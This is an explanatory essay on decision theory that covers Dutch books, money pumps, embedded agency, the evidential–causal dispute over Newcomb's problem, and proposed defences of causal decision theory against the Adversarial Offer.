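# Self-modification, zero-probability events and the exploitation of embedded agents

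## Dutch books, money pumps and agents that are part of their world

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In the standard version, the agent has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in each way the world might be, and a utility (a number for how much it values the outcome) for each outcome. It picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by the credences. Since the 1920s, philosophers have tested rules of this kind by asking whether an opponent could take money from someone who followed them. An agent is exploitable if its rule leads it to accept offers that leave it worse off than if it had declined them all.

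An embedded agent is part of the world it bets on, whereas most of the classical work treats the agent as outside that world. This gives an exploiter more options, because other people can predict, copy or tamper with an embedded agent, and the agent may have credences about its own actions.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee the agent a loss. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who remarked in "Truth and Probability" (1926) that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* builds the argument from a ticket that pays a fixed stake if some claim is true and nothing if it is false. An agent with credence q in the claim regards q times the stake as a fair price, and will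 buy or sell the ticket at that price.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. These credences sum to 1.2, but they should sum to 1. A bookie sells the agent two tickets for $0.60 each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it does not.

| Tomorrow | Ticket on rain | Ticket on no rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | −$0.20 |
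| No rain | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.20 |

The agent has paid $1.20 for a guaranteed $1. If the credences had summed to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.4, the bookie would have bought the tickets instead, paying $0.80 for the same guaranteed $1. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if an agent's betting odds obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees it a loss.

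The philosopher Brian Hedden has pointed out that the example relies on an unstated assumption. The usual calculation weights the rain ticket's $0.40 gain by 0.6 and its $0.60 loss by 0.4, which comes to zero, so the ticket looks fair. But this agent's credence in no rain is 0.6. If it weighted the loss by that figure, it would value the ticket at minus $0.12 and refuse it. The argument therefore assumes part of what it is meant to prove, that credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1.

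What a Dutch book shows is also less clear than its arithmetic. The agent can decline to bet, and a confused or generous bookie could reverse every trade and give it a sure gain, which Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". So many defenders follow Ramsey and treat the loss as a symptom of inconsistent valuation. The two tickets together guarantee one dollar, and an agent that values them at $1.20 is valuing the same thing differently depending on how it is packaged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument holds given some substantial assumptions about how beliefs guide choices, but the simpler claim that incoherent people will lose money does not.

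A bookie can also spread the bets over time, which makes the book diachronic. David Lewis devised the best-known example, against an agent that plans to change its credences in the wrong way when it learns something. Suppose the agent thinks fog has probability 0.5 and that, given fog, a certain ship will be late with probability 0.8. It also plans, if it learns that there is fog, to move its credence in lateness to 0.6. In the morning the bookie sells it the following tickets:

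- $1 if there is fog and the ship is late, for $0.40
- $0.80 if there is no fog, for $0.40
- $0.20 if there is fog, for $0.10

The agent has spent $0.90. If there is no fog, it collects $0.80 and is down ten cents. If there is fog, it collects $0.20 on the last ticket, and the bookie then pays the agent its new price of $0.60 for a $1 ticket on the ship being late. The agent's first ticket covers whatever it owes on this one, so it has again collected $0.80 and is down ten cents. Bas van Fraassen noticed that the bookie has to know in the morning how the agent will revise its beliefs. Someone who changes her mind without planning to gives the bookie no rule for predicting her new beliefs.

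### Trades that go in a circle

A money pump exploits an agent's preferences through a series of trades. The agent prefers each trade, but ends up having paid for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments*, which uses such trades to defend expected utility theory, begins with a newly hired academic and a corrupt dean in 1955. The academic has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because the better title is worth the small drop in pay, and he prefers the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate professorship for the same reason. His preferences therefore form a cycle. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the academic has his original contract back and $60 less, and the dean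 is ready to offer him the assistant professorship again.

This version works only on someone who does not look ahead. If the academic knows all three offers in advance, he can reason backwards from the last. He would pay for the final swap, so accepting the second would leave him with the full professorship minus his payments, which he likes less than the assistant professorship. He therefore takes the first swap, refuses the second, and keeps a job he prefers to the one he started with.

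A better-designed scheme exploits him anyway. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls it the Upfront Money Pump. The dean first asks for a small fee to end the offers and leave the academic as a full professor. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. At the last stage he would take the assistant post over the full one, so refusing the associate post would leave him an assistant professor. He prefers the associate post to that, so he would accept it at the middle stage. Refusing to pay the fee would therefore leave him an associate professor, and he prefers the full professorship even after paying the fee, so he pays. If he had refused all three offers, he would have kept the full professorship and all his money.

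One might object that the academic did nothing wrong in paying, since he could not make his later self turn down the assistant post. The book grants this but blames his preferences, because their circularity is why he could not count on his later self. This seems right about the academic, but it leaves open what to say about an agent that *can* control its later self, for instance by editing the program that will make the later choice.

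### When a loss counts against the agent

Anyone will lose bets against a bookie who has seen tomorrow's newspaper, and almost anyone can lose out in a sequence of deals if the later ones come as a surprise. Neither kind of loss reveals much about how the loser makes decisions. A fair test therefore requires that the bookie know no more than the agent and that the agent know the whole sequence of offers in advance. *Money-Pump Arguments* imposes both conditions, and the second required replacing the dean's first scheme with the upfront one.

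Christopher Hitchcock pressed the first condition in the literature on diachronic Dutch books. William Talbott had described a woman who is nearly certain that she ate spaghetti last night. She eats it about one night in ten and expects to have forgotten the meal in a year's time, so she predicts that her credence will then be about 0.1. A bookie can profit from this predictable drop, but he may have to use information that she will no longer have. Forgetting the meal is not irrational, and under the first condition she is not judged irrational for it.

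Equal knowledge between bookie and agent seems necessary, but not sufficient, for a Dutch book to count against the agent's rationality. In an example of David Christensen's, a man knows he has taken a drug that will convince him, an hour from now, that he can fly. A bookie can profit from the coming change without knowing anything the man doesn't. It would still be foolish of the man to become confident now that he can fly, just to bring his present credence into line with his later one.

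When the scheme depends on a prediction of what the agent will do, the first condition seems to fail, because whoever has the prediction knows something the agent does not. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, avoid this by using an outside predictor, who puts money into boxes according to the prediction, closes them and passes them to the seller. The seller never looks inside, and so knows exactly what the buyer knows. Oesterheld and Conitzer also require that the buyer know all the rules from the start.

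### Agents inside the world they reason about

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. The game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he looks for the presses that give the best result. He never needs to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy, by contrast, is in the environment she is trying to improve. She has no clear boundary where her inputs and outputs cross, she is smaller than the world she has to model, she can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

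Formal theories of rational agency mostly describe agents like Alexei, who are separate from their environment. Demski and Garrabrant's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, but no computer program could run AIXI itself, so none of those environments can contain it.

An exploiter can take advantage of Emmy in ways that wouldn't work on Alexei, for example by predicting her choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a buyer that is a deterministic computer program. A seller with the source code can work out what the buyer will do, however sophisticated the code is. They think something similar plausibly holds for any physical agent that chooses deterministically, because someone could in principle build or simulate an atom-by-atom copy and watch what it does. Copies raise a difficulty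 even when nobody has bad intentions. Suppose two robots with the same code and the same history must each decide whether to cooperate with the other. Each can be confident that the other will make the same choice, although neither has any influence on the other.

The action Emmy chooses is also, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "just another fact about the environment", so she can apparently have a credence in it, and a bookie can offer her bets on it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that someone still making up her mind has no degree of belief about what she will do. James Joyce replied that she may have one, just as she may about anything else. Using bets to measure that degree of belief can distort it, much as a thermometer may warm or cool the liquid it is measuring, because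 a bet on her own action gives her a reason to perform it.

Because Emmy is made of parts, she or someone else can rearrange them. In self-modification, an agent changes its own procedure, beliefs or preferences. In binding, it fixes a later choice in advance so that its later self cannot depart from it. The academic in the dean's office could have used either. Neither is automatically safe, since Emmy has to judge with her present faculties whether a change would be an improvement, and Demski and Garrabrant ask how she could be sure that she was not altering her original goals.

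### Two ways to value an action

Alexei can feed a button press into the function to work out what would happen if he pressed it. Emmy has no such function, and for her the question "what would happen if I did this?" has at least two readings.

On one reading she asks what she should expect upon learning that she had done it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action for which that expectation is highest. Write *s* for a possible state of the world, U(a, s) for the utility of doing *a* in that state, and P for the agent's credences. The conditional expectation is

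edt(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

where Σ means that one adds up the terms for all the states, and P(s | a), the probability of *s* given *a*, equals P(s and a) divided by P(a). The division means that edt(a) has no value when the agent gives the action probability zero.

On the other reading she asks what the action would bring about if something simply set it in place from outside, leaving alone everything that the action does not affect. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of maximising this causal expectation. If the states *s* describe only matters outside the agent's influence, including how outcomes depend on what it does, the formula (in a version due to Lewis) is

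cdt(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Only the first formula's weights treat the action as evidence about which state holds. For most everyday choices, the two formulas favour the same action. Studying raises a student's chance of passing an exam and is also evidence that the student will pass, so both favour studying. They can differ when an action is a sign of something good or bad that it does nothing to cause, for example when one medical condition produces both a habit and a disease.

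Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which they differ. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. Earlier, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

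| Action | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and treat dollars as utilities. Then

edt(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

edt(both) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

so a follower of EDT takes one box. For the causal expectation, let *p* be the agent's credence that the million is already there. Its choice cannot change that, so the same *p* goes into both lines:

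cdt(one box) = p × $1,000,000

cdt(both) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*. A follower of CDT who is almost sure that it will take both will also be almost sure that the predictor predicted this. Its *p* will therefore be a little over 0.01, and it will value taking both at about $11,000, which nearly matches the evidential figure. The two calculations differ mainly on the value of taking only one box, which this agent is not going to do. That value is $990,000 on the evidential calculation and about $10,000 on the causal one.

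The conflict arises even if the predictor is barely better than chance. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that with these prizes EDT and CDT give different advice as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. The problem does require that nothing the agent knows about itself reveals the prediction. Neal discusses a published version set in a game show, in which the predictor asks one contestant a single question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. At that point even a follower of EDT should take both.

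Philosophers have disagreed about the answer for fifty-seven years. One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that refusing the $1,000 does not add money to the opaque box. Neal sides with the two-boxers when the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which he thinks would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent then cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice affects what goes into the box, so even CDT favours taking one box.

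The two-boxer in Newcomb's problem is not exploited, because they pay nothing and leave with at least $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a causal reasoner who expects the opaque box to be empty would not pay more than $1,000 to play. Showing that one rule earns less than another in a particular setting also proves little. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, observes that for almost any pair of theories, each does better on average than the other in some cases. The easiest way to construct such a case is to pay people for using the favoured theory. A loss that the agent chose, and could have avoided by declining, is harder to dismiss.

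### Rules and procedures

So far "EDT" and "CDT" have named standards that a choice can meet or fail to meet. A decision rule in this sense is different from a decision procedure, which is the process an agent runs to choose. Similarly, arithmetic has one standard for a correct sum but many ways of reaching it, such as working on paper, using an abacus or asking someone else. A choice made from habit can therefore meet CDT's standard, and we can ask what CDT recommends to an agent that has never calculated an expectation and sometimes acts at random.

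The distinction matters for embedded agents because a predictor examines the procedure. It reads the agent's code or scans its brain, then fills the box according to what the agent will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise over Newcomb's problem that depends on this. Someone who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, and CDT can endorse doing so because the disposition will cause the predictor to put the million in. Once the boxes are full, CDT still counts taking both as the rational act. The best procedure to have, by CDT's own standard, is therefore one that will later choose an act CDT considers irrational.

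A person may find such a disposition hard to acquire, but a program that can rewrite itself might need to change only a few lines. One question is therefore whether an exploitable agent has to give up its rule, or can change itself so that it satisfies the rule without loss. Such rewriting could also make the agent certain of what it will do, so that every other action has probability zero and expectations conditional on those actions are undefined. Probability zero causes trouble in ordinary betting too. An agent that gives an event probability zero should be willing to give away a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. This is the simplest weak Dutch book, a bet that can lose money and can never gain any. The agent loses nothing if the event really cannot happen, but people give probability zero to things that logic does not exclude, and an embedded agent may do so with its own actions.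 The other question is what follows if the agent treats events with probability zero as impossible.

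## The case that predictable causal reasoners can be made to lose money

Newcomb's problem does not show that CDT is exploitable, so CDT's critics need a different case. Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed one, the Adversarial Offer, which also uses a predictor and closed boxes.

### The Adversarial Offer

A seller has two closed boxes, B1 and B2, and asks $1 for each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she thought it would not buy. Whatever the buyer does, the probability that she predicted it correctly is 0.75, and both of them know this. The buyer wants only to maximise its expected winnings, and it has no random device whose result she cannot foresee.

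| Seller's prediction | Contents of B1 | Contents of B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer takes B1 | $0 | $3 |
| Buyer takes B2 | $3 | $0 |
| Buyer takes neither | $3 | $3 |

Suppose the buyer takes B1. With probability 0.75 the seller saw this coming and the box is empty. With probability 0.25 she expected something else and the box holds $3. On average, then, the buyer gets $0.75 for its dollar. The same goes for B2, and declining costs nothing:

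edt(B1) = edt(B2) = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

edt(neither) = $0

A follower of EDT therefore declines. A follower of CDT does the sum with a different probability, namely its credence that the box contains money *before* it takes its own choice as evidence. Let p1, p2 and p0 be its credences that the seller predicted B1, B2 and neither. B1 contains money if she predicted either of the other two outcomes, and likewise for B2, so

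cdt(B1) = (p0 + p2) × $3 − $1

cdt(B2) = (p0 + p1) × $3 − $1

The three credences add up to 1, so the two sums in brackets add up to 1 + p0, which is at least 1. At least one of the sums must therefore be one half or more. So whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, there is at least one box that it considers at least 50% likely to contain $3. Buying that box has an expected value of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Declining is worth nothing, so CDT favours buying.

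Knowing the seller's skill does not help the buyer. If it notices that it is leaning towards B1, it concludes that B1 is probably empty, so B2 looks like the better purchase. But once it has paid for B2, it has the same reason to think that B2 is probably empty. Its estimate of what B2's contents are worth on average falls from at least $1.50 before the purchase to $0.75 afterwards, only because it has learned what it chose.

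Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), trace such losses to the way CDT handles hypotheticals. A causal reasoner imagines its own action changing while everything outside its influence stays the same, including anything in its environment that runs the same decision procedure. If it faces a predictor it knows to be perfect, it must therefore imagine the predictor failing this once. A defender of CDT could answer that asking about an action's effects just means holding the past fixed, so this diagnosis will not persuade someone who isn't already worried by the loss.

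Philosophers had discussed dilemmas like this for decades. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory, a man learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has predicted which he will do. Whichever he chooses, he has reason to wish he had chosen the other. But he has no safe option, so his misfortune is little evidence about the quality of his decision rule. In the Adversarial Offer, the agent pays for either choice and is free to decline both.

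### Paying to avoid the offer

So far the buyer loses money only in expectation. It makes $2 a quarter of the time, and CDT and EDT disagree about what an agent should expect. A sure loss would be better evidence. Since the buyer regrets every purchase, the seller could try to guarantee a loss by letting it return its box for a small fee. But a buyer that foresees returning the box may not buy it, so Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra offer at the beginning.

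In the second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and the sale is due on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She does not try to predict whether the buyer will accept this offer, and the buyer cannot commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

On Monday, Tuesday's purchase is just another future event for the buyer to predict. It knows that it will buy one of the boxes, even if it does not know which, and that the box it buys will contain money with probability 0.25. So

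cdt(pay) = −$0.20

cdt(do not pay) = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

and it pays. It has now lost twenty cents for certain, when it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. The academic who paid the dean's upfront fee was in much the same position, since he too was buying protection from his own later choice.

It makes no difference which rule the buyer uses on Monday. A follower of EDT who knew that it would be using CDT on Tuesday would also pay the fee, because of what CDT recommends on Tuesday. The seller would prefer that the buyer refuse to pay it, because she gains an average of $0.25 from a sale. Someone who chose a plan for both days on Monday and stuck to it could avoid the fee, but this would not help in the original version, where there is only one decision. The original version also matters to anyone who doubts that losses spread over time count against a rule.

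### How accurate the seller has to be

An accuracy of 0.75 may sound demanding. In fact anything above one half will do, provided the seller adjusts the prize. Suppose that she is right with probability ½ + ε, where ε is her edge over guessing, and puts $X instead of $3 in the boxes. Two conditions have to hold:

- The buyer must want a box. One box has at least an even chance of containing the prize, so this is guaranteed if ½ × X − 1 > 0, which means X > 2.
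- The seller must profit. The box that the buyer takes contains the prize with probability ½ − ε, so she needs 1 − (½ − ε) × X > 0, which means X < 2/(1 − 2ε).

Any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) satisfies both, and the gap between those figures exists whenever ε is greater than zero.

| Seller's accuracy | Prizes that work | Example | Seller's average profit per sale | Least value CDT gives the better box |
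|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.00 to $2.04 | $2.02 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| 60% | $2.00 to $2.50 | $2.20 | $0.12 | $0.10 |
| 75% | $2.00 to $4.00 | $3.00 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| 90% | $2.00 to $10.00 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 |

A follower of CDT always buys a box, so a seller who fills one at random will be right half the time. The buyer is safe only if no seller can do better.

### Whether the buyer can be unpredictable

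There is some evidence that people are predictable enough for someone to play the seller's part, which a defender of CDT might deny even while accepting the arithmetic. Rock-paper-scissors resembles the Adversarial Offer in that each player wants to avoid doing what the other expects, yet most people fall into patterns. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that by October 2020 had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it had lost. Its opponents had little at stake, however, and may not have tried very hard.

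The defender can reply that such people are not really following CDT, because following it includes outguessing the seller, or at least being random enough that she gains nothing by guessing. But a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same inputs, cannot do this against a seller who has its code and its inputs. The defender would have to say that no deterministic program can follow CDT, and Oesterheld and Conitzer find that conclusion unsatisfactory. It also fits badly with the idea of CDT as a standard for choices. If the program's credences favour B2 and it takes B2, it has met the standard, even if someone else knew that it would.

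Neal's newer and more careful version of the defence concerns Newcomb insurance, a puzzle by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the participant to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The transparent box is always empty. After choosing but before opening anything, the participant must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

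Two of the four possible plans do worse than some other plan whatever the prediction was. Of the remaining two, taking one box and betting "wrong" yields $75 for certain, while taking both boxes and betting "wrong" yields $175 if the predictor expected one box and loses $25 if it expected two. Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time. A participant who leans towards taking both boxes will think the predictor probably foresaw it, which makes the one-box plan look better. Leaning towards one box has the opposite effect, so the participant goes back and forth.

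Neal imagines a participant with a display that shows a tentative choice and a button that changes it. A hidden clock will make the choice final. The participant presses the button whenever the other plan looks better, and eventually spends about half the time on each choice, so the outcome depends on when the clock stops. Predicting it with even 80% accuracy would require simulating the whole person in detail, because an uncomfortable chair or a passing thought about dinner could change the timing. Neal concludes that nobody could stage this puzzle by ordinary means. He adds that rules against randomising would in effect forbid the participant to use CDT, since applying CDT produces the randomness. He finds it an interesting question whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer, but does not settle it.

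The argument probably extends to some human buyers. Someone who deliberates between B1 and B2 in this way will go through the same reversals, and a seller would struggle to guess where they stop. But she needs to be right only slightly more than half the time, and the rock-paper-scissors results suggest that people who try to be random in their heads are often more predictable than that. Neal also stipulates that the participants are human. In a deterministic program, the reversals are steps in a computation. The program can't predict the result, but a seller who knows the inputs, including when the clock will stop, can run the same steps and read off the last one.

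### Letting the buyer toss a coin

Perhaps, then, the buyer should have a real source of randomness. If it chooses a box by tossing a fair coin and the seller cannot predict the result, the box it takes contains money at least half the time. The buyer then gains at least $0.50 on average, at the seller's expense.

Orthodox CDT does not require the buyer to toss the coin, however. The causal expectation of tossing is the average of cdt(B1) and cdt(B2), so it is never higher than that of taking the better box, and it is equal only when the boxes are tied. A buyer that settles ties in alphabetical order satisfies CDT, never tosses a coin, and goes on losing money. The seller could also try to prevent ties, for example by always adding an extra cent to B1.

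Ahmed made the point in a 2014 paper, "Dicing with Death", which Lu's *On Dicing with Death* describes as a version of the Damascus story in which the agent can pay to use a randomising device. Under CDT, the agent should not pay, because using the device is worth the average of the two cities minus the fee, which is less than the value of the better city. Yet paying seems sensible, since Death can predict the agent but not the device. Lu defends CDT by questioning both of the story's unusual features, Death's powers of prediction and the costly device.

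Suppose the buyer tosses a coin whenever the boxes are tied. The seller can then change the rules, and Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss several ways to do so. For example, she might leave both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. She can't predict how the coin will land, but the decision to toss it may be as predictable as any other. This variant doesn't reliably make money, because the proof that CDT favours buying assumed that at least one box is full, and a buyer that suspects both are empty may decline.

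The seller does better if she can watch the buyer and remove the money when she sees it take out a coin or detects the brain activity of someone thinking "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Randomising now *causes* the boxes to be empty, so CDT itself advises against it. The buyer then faces the original problem again and buys a box. Alternatively, the seller can go back to leaving the boxes empty for predicted randomisers and raise the prize. If the buyer is 90% sure that both boxes are empty, one of them still has at least a 5% chance of containing money, and a prize above $20 makes that box worth more than the dollar it costs. She would need to know the buyer's credences to set the prize.

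The seller in these variants invents a new rule each time the buyer finds a way out, which can look like cheating, but giving the buyer a free and private coin is also an assumption. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, had already noted that randomising might be costly, or that a hostile predictor might foresee the decision to randomise or even its result. A deterministic program cannot randomise at all. It can run a random-number generator, but the output follows from the generator's code and starting value, so a seller who has those can compute it. Connecting the program to a physical source of noise would help, but the buyer would then no longer be deterministic.

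### Requiring a ratifiable choice

The buyer regrets its purchase as soon as it has made it, so one might amend CDT to rule out choices of that kind. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, introduced a suitable test, which he called ratifiability. An option is ratifiable if it is still causally best once the agent believes it will take it. Skyrms made this exact. In the notation used here, let

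cdt(b | a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(b, s)

be the causal expectation of *b*, calculated with the credences the agent would have if it learned that it was going to do *a*. Then *a* is ratifiable if cdt(a | a) is at least as high as cdt(b | a) for every alternative *b*. The figure cdt(a | a) is the same as edt(a), so the test compares the conditional expectation of the chosen option with causal expectations for the others.

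In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, someone who expects to take one box values that at $990,000 and taking both at $991,000. One-boxing therefore fails the test. Someone who expects to take both values the options at $10,000 and $11,000, so two-boxing passes. For the Adversarial Offer, suppose that the seller's mistakes are split evenly between the two things the buyer did not do:

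| What the buyer expects to do | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B1 | −$0.25 | $1.625 | $0 |
| Take B2 | $1.625 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Decline | $1.625 | $1.625 | $0 |

In every row, some other option looks better than the one the buyer expects to take. This is true even of declining, because a buyer that is sure it will decline thinks both boxes are probably full. None of the three options is ratifiable, so the buyer cannot follow an instruction to choose a ratifiable one.

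Skyrms knew this could happen. In his Mean Demon case, a predictor arranges a loss of 50 if it foresees one act and a loss of 100 if it foresees the other, and neither act is ratifiable. He suggests that someone who foresees this may as well ignore ratifiability and take the act with the highest current expected utility, despite the regret to come. In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who follows that advice still pays $1 for a box.

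If the buyer has an unpredictable coin, its only ratifiable option is to take each box with probability one half, which makes money. But the amendment then depends on the coin, and it fails again if the seller leaves both boxes empty for anyone she expects to randomise. A buyer that expects to toss the coin will think the boxes are empty and prefer to decline, while a buyer that expects to decline will think they are full and prefer to take one.

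Neal's idea about simulations, which led CDT agents to take one box when the predictor was nearly perfect, does not help here either. Suppose the seller makes her prediction by running one exact simulation of the buyer, and the simulated buyer wants the real one to profit. If the buyer expects both copies to take B1, it will prefer B2 whichever copy it is. If it is real, it will find $3 in B2. If it is the simulation, choosing B2 will cause the seller to put $3 in B1, where the real buyer will collect it. If the buyer expects both copies to decline, it will think the real one should buy, since both boxes are full, and the simulation's choice makes no difference. So there is still no ratifiable option.

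Two copies could avoid this by randomizing independently. If each chose among the three options at random, the real buyer would gain about $0.67 on average. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, an agent that is unsure whether it is a simulation can follow CDT and still act as it would have wanted to commit to acting beforehand. The proof requires each copy's action to be an independent random draw, and the paper shows that this requirement cannot be dropped. A deterministic program doesn't meet it, because two runs on the same inputs always produce the same action.

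### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Skyrms also suggested treating deliberation as a process that takes time. As *Back to ratificationism?* describes it, the agent starts out unsure what it will do and calculates which option has the highest causal expectation. It then becomes more confident that it will take that option. This changes its beliefs about the world, so it recalculates until its beliefs stop changing. If the changes are continuous, the process always reaches such an equilibrium. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the simplest version of the updating rule, in which the probability of an act rises or falls at a rate proportional to its advantage over the alternative.

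Suppose a buyer is 60% confident it will choose B1 and 40% confident it will choose B2. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the seller's only errors are mistaking one box for the other. The probability that she predicted B1 is then 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55, so B1 is worth 0.45 × $3 − $1 = $0.35 and B2 is worth 0.55 × $3 − $1 = $0.65. The buyer therefore shifts towards B2 and keeps adjusting until it is equally confident of each. Both boxes are then worth $0.50, so it has no reason to shift again, and it never prefers to decline, which is worth $0.

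According to Huttegger, James Joyce holds that a fully rational decision must come from a maximally informed state of mind, so an agent should not act on its first calculation if further thought would change the answer. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation Revisited*, Joyce uses Skyrms's model to explain away supposed counterexamples to CDT. Frank Arntzenius has endorsed a similar approach, and Neal shows that it can work well in a version of Newcomb insurance where the predictor simulates the participant. One equilibrium in that game is to be certain of taking one box and betting that the predictor was right. This equilibrium is worth about $125, more than any other, and EDT recommends the same plan.

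In the Adversarial Offer, however, the buyer ends up undecided and still has to act. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Skyrms sometimes describes this state as no more than having certain credences about one's own action. In Death in Damascus, the man should end up giving equal credence to each city, but nothing in that tells him to choose at random. If the same is true of the buyer, it has the right credences, takes one of two boxes that it values equally, and loses $0.25 on average, because the seller is still right three times out of four. If the equilibrium instead means that the buyer chooses at random, with odds the seller can't beat, it makes money, but this is the coin defence again. A deterministic program can work out the equilibrium, but some further line of its code then has to pick the box, and the seller can read that line too.

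It is also hard to call the buyer maximally informed. At equilibrium it assigns a probability of 0.5 to B1 containing money, but this would fall to 0.25 if it learned that it was taking B1, so its choice carries information that it hasn't used. Huttegger discusses an idea from Jeffrey and Ellery Eells on which this gap should close, because a reflective agent learns about its own beliefs and desires until its action gives it no new information. A buyer that knew as much about its own leanings as the seller did could beat her by taking whichever box she was less likely to have predicted. But when the seller runs the buyer's code, her copy goes through the same reflection and discovers whatever the buyer discovers about itself.

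### Using a range of probabilities

The remaining repair changes the buyer's beliefs. The proof that CDT favours a purchase assumes that the buyer has a single credence for each possible prediction. A buyer with imprecise probabilities has a set of candidate credences and does not choose between them. It can judge each option by the candidate that gives it the lowest expected value, and pick the option for which that value is highest. Decision theorists call this rule maxmin, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised it in 1989.

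The set might include the credences the buyer would have if it knew it was taking B1, and those it would have if it knew it was taking B2. Under the first, B1 has a 0.25 chance of containing money and is worth −$0.25. Under the second, the same is true of B2. Each box is therefore worth −$0.25 or less in the worst case, while declining is worth $0 on every candidate, so the buyer declines. Changing the prize does not help the seller, because any prize that gives her a profit also makes each box a losing purchase on one of these candidates. In the version with an opt-out, a buyer that knows it will decline on Tuesday has no reason to pay on Monday.

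The repaired theory still counts as a form of CDT because it never chooses an action when another would do better whatever the predictor did. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the candidate probabilities that the million is there range from 0.01 to 0.99. In the worst case, taking one box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so the buyer takes both. The theory also does not require the buyer to outwit the seller. Unlike the other defences, it lets a deterministic program whose code everyone knows keep its money.

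An agent that declines both boxes has to give up a principle that many people find plausible. The boxes are roughly complementary bets, since if one is empty the other is full, and some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two such bets on suitable terms. Anyone who maximises expected utility with a single set of credences will do so, and the seller relies on this. Seamus Bradley has argued that an agent with imprecise probabilities should not accept the principle. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this use of imprecise probabilities favourably, but as a substantial change to CDT, and they call the Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to the theory in its orthodox form.

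This kind of caution can make the buyer forgo a profit even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose a friend who makes no predictions hides $3 in one of two boxes, by a method the buyer knows nothing about, and sells either box for $1. If the buyer considers probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75 that the money is in B1, the worst-case expected profit for each box is again −$0.25, and it turns down both. By flipping a coin to choose a box, it could have expected to make $0.50.

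## The case that causal and conditional expectations must agree

The Adversarial Offer exploits causal reasoners in one specially built situation, and the seller needs a prediction of what the buyer will do. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, argues more generally that if an agent gives an action a probability above zero, and its causal and conditional expectations for that action differ, a bookie can add a pair of bets that guarantee the agent a loss, without having to predict anything.

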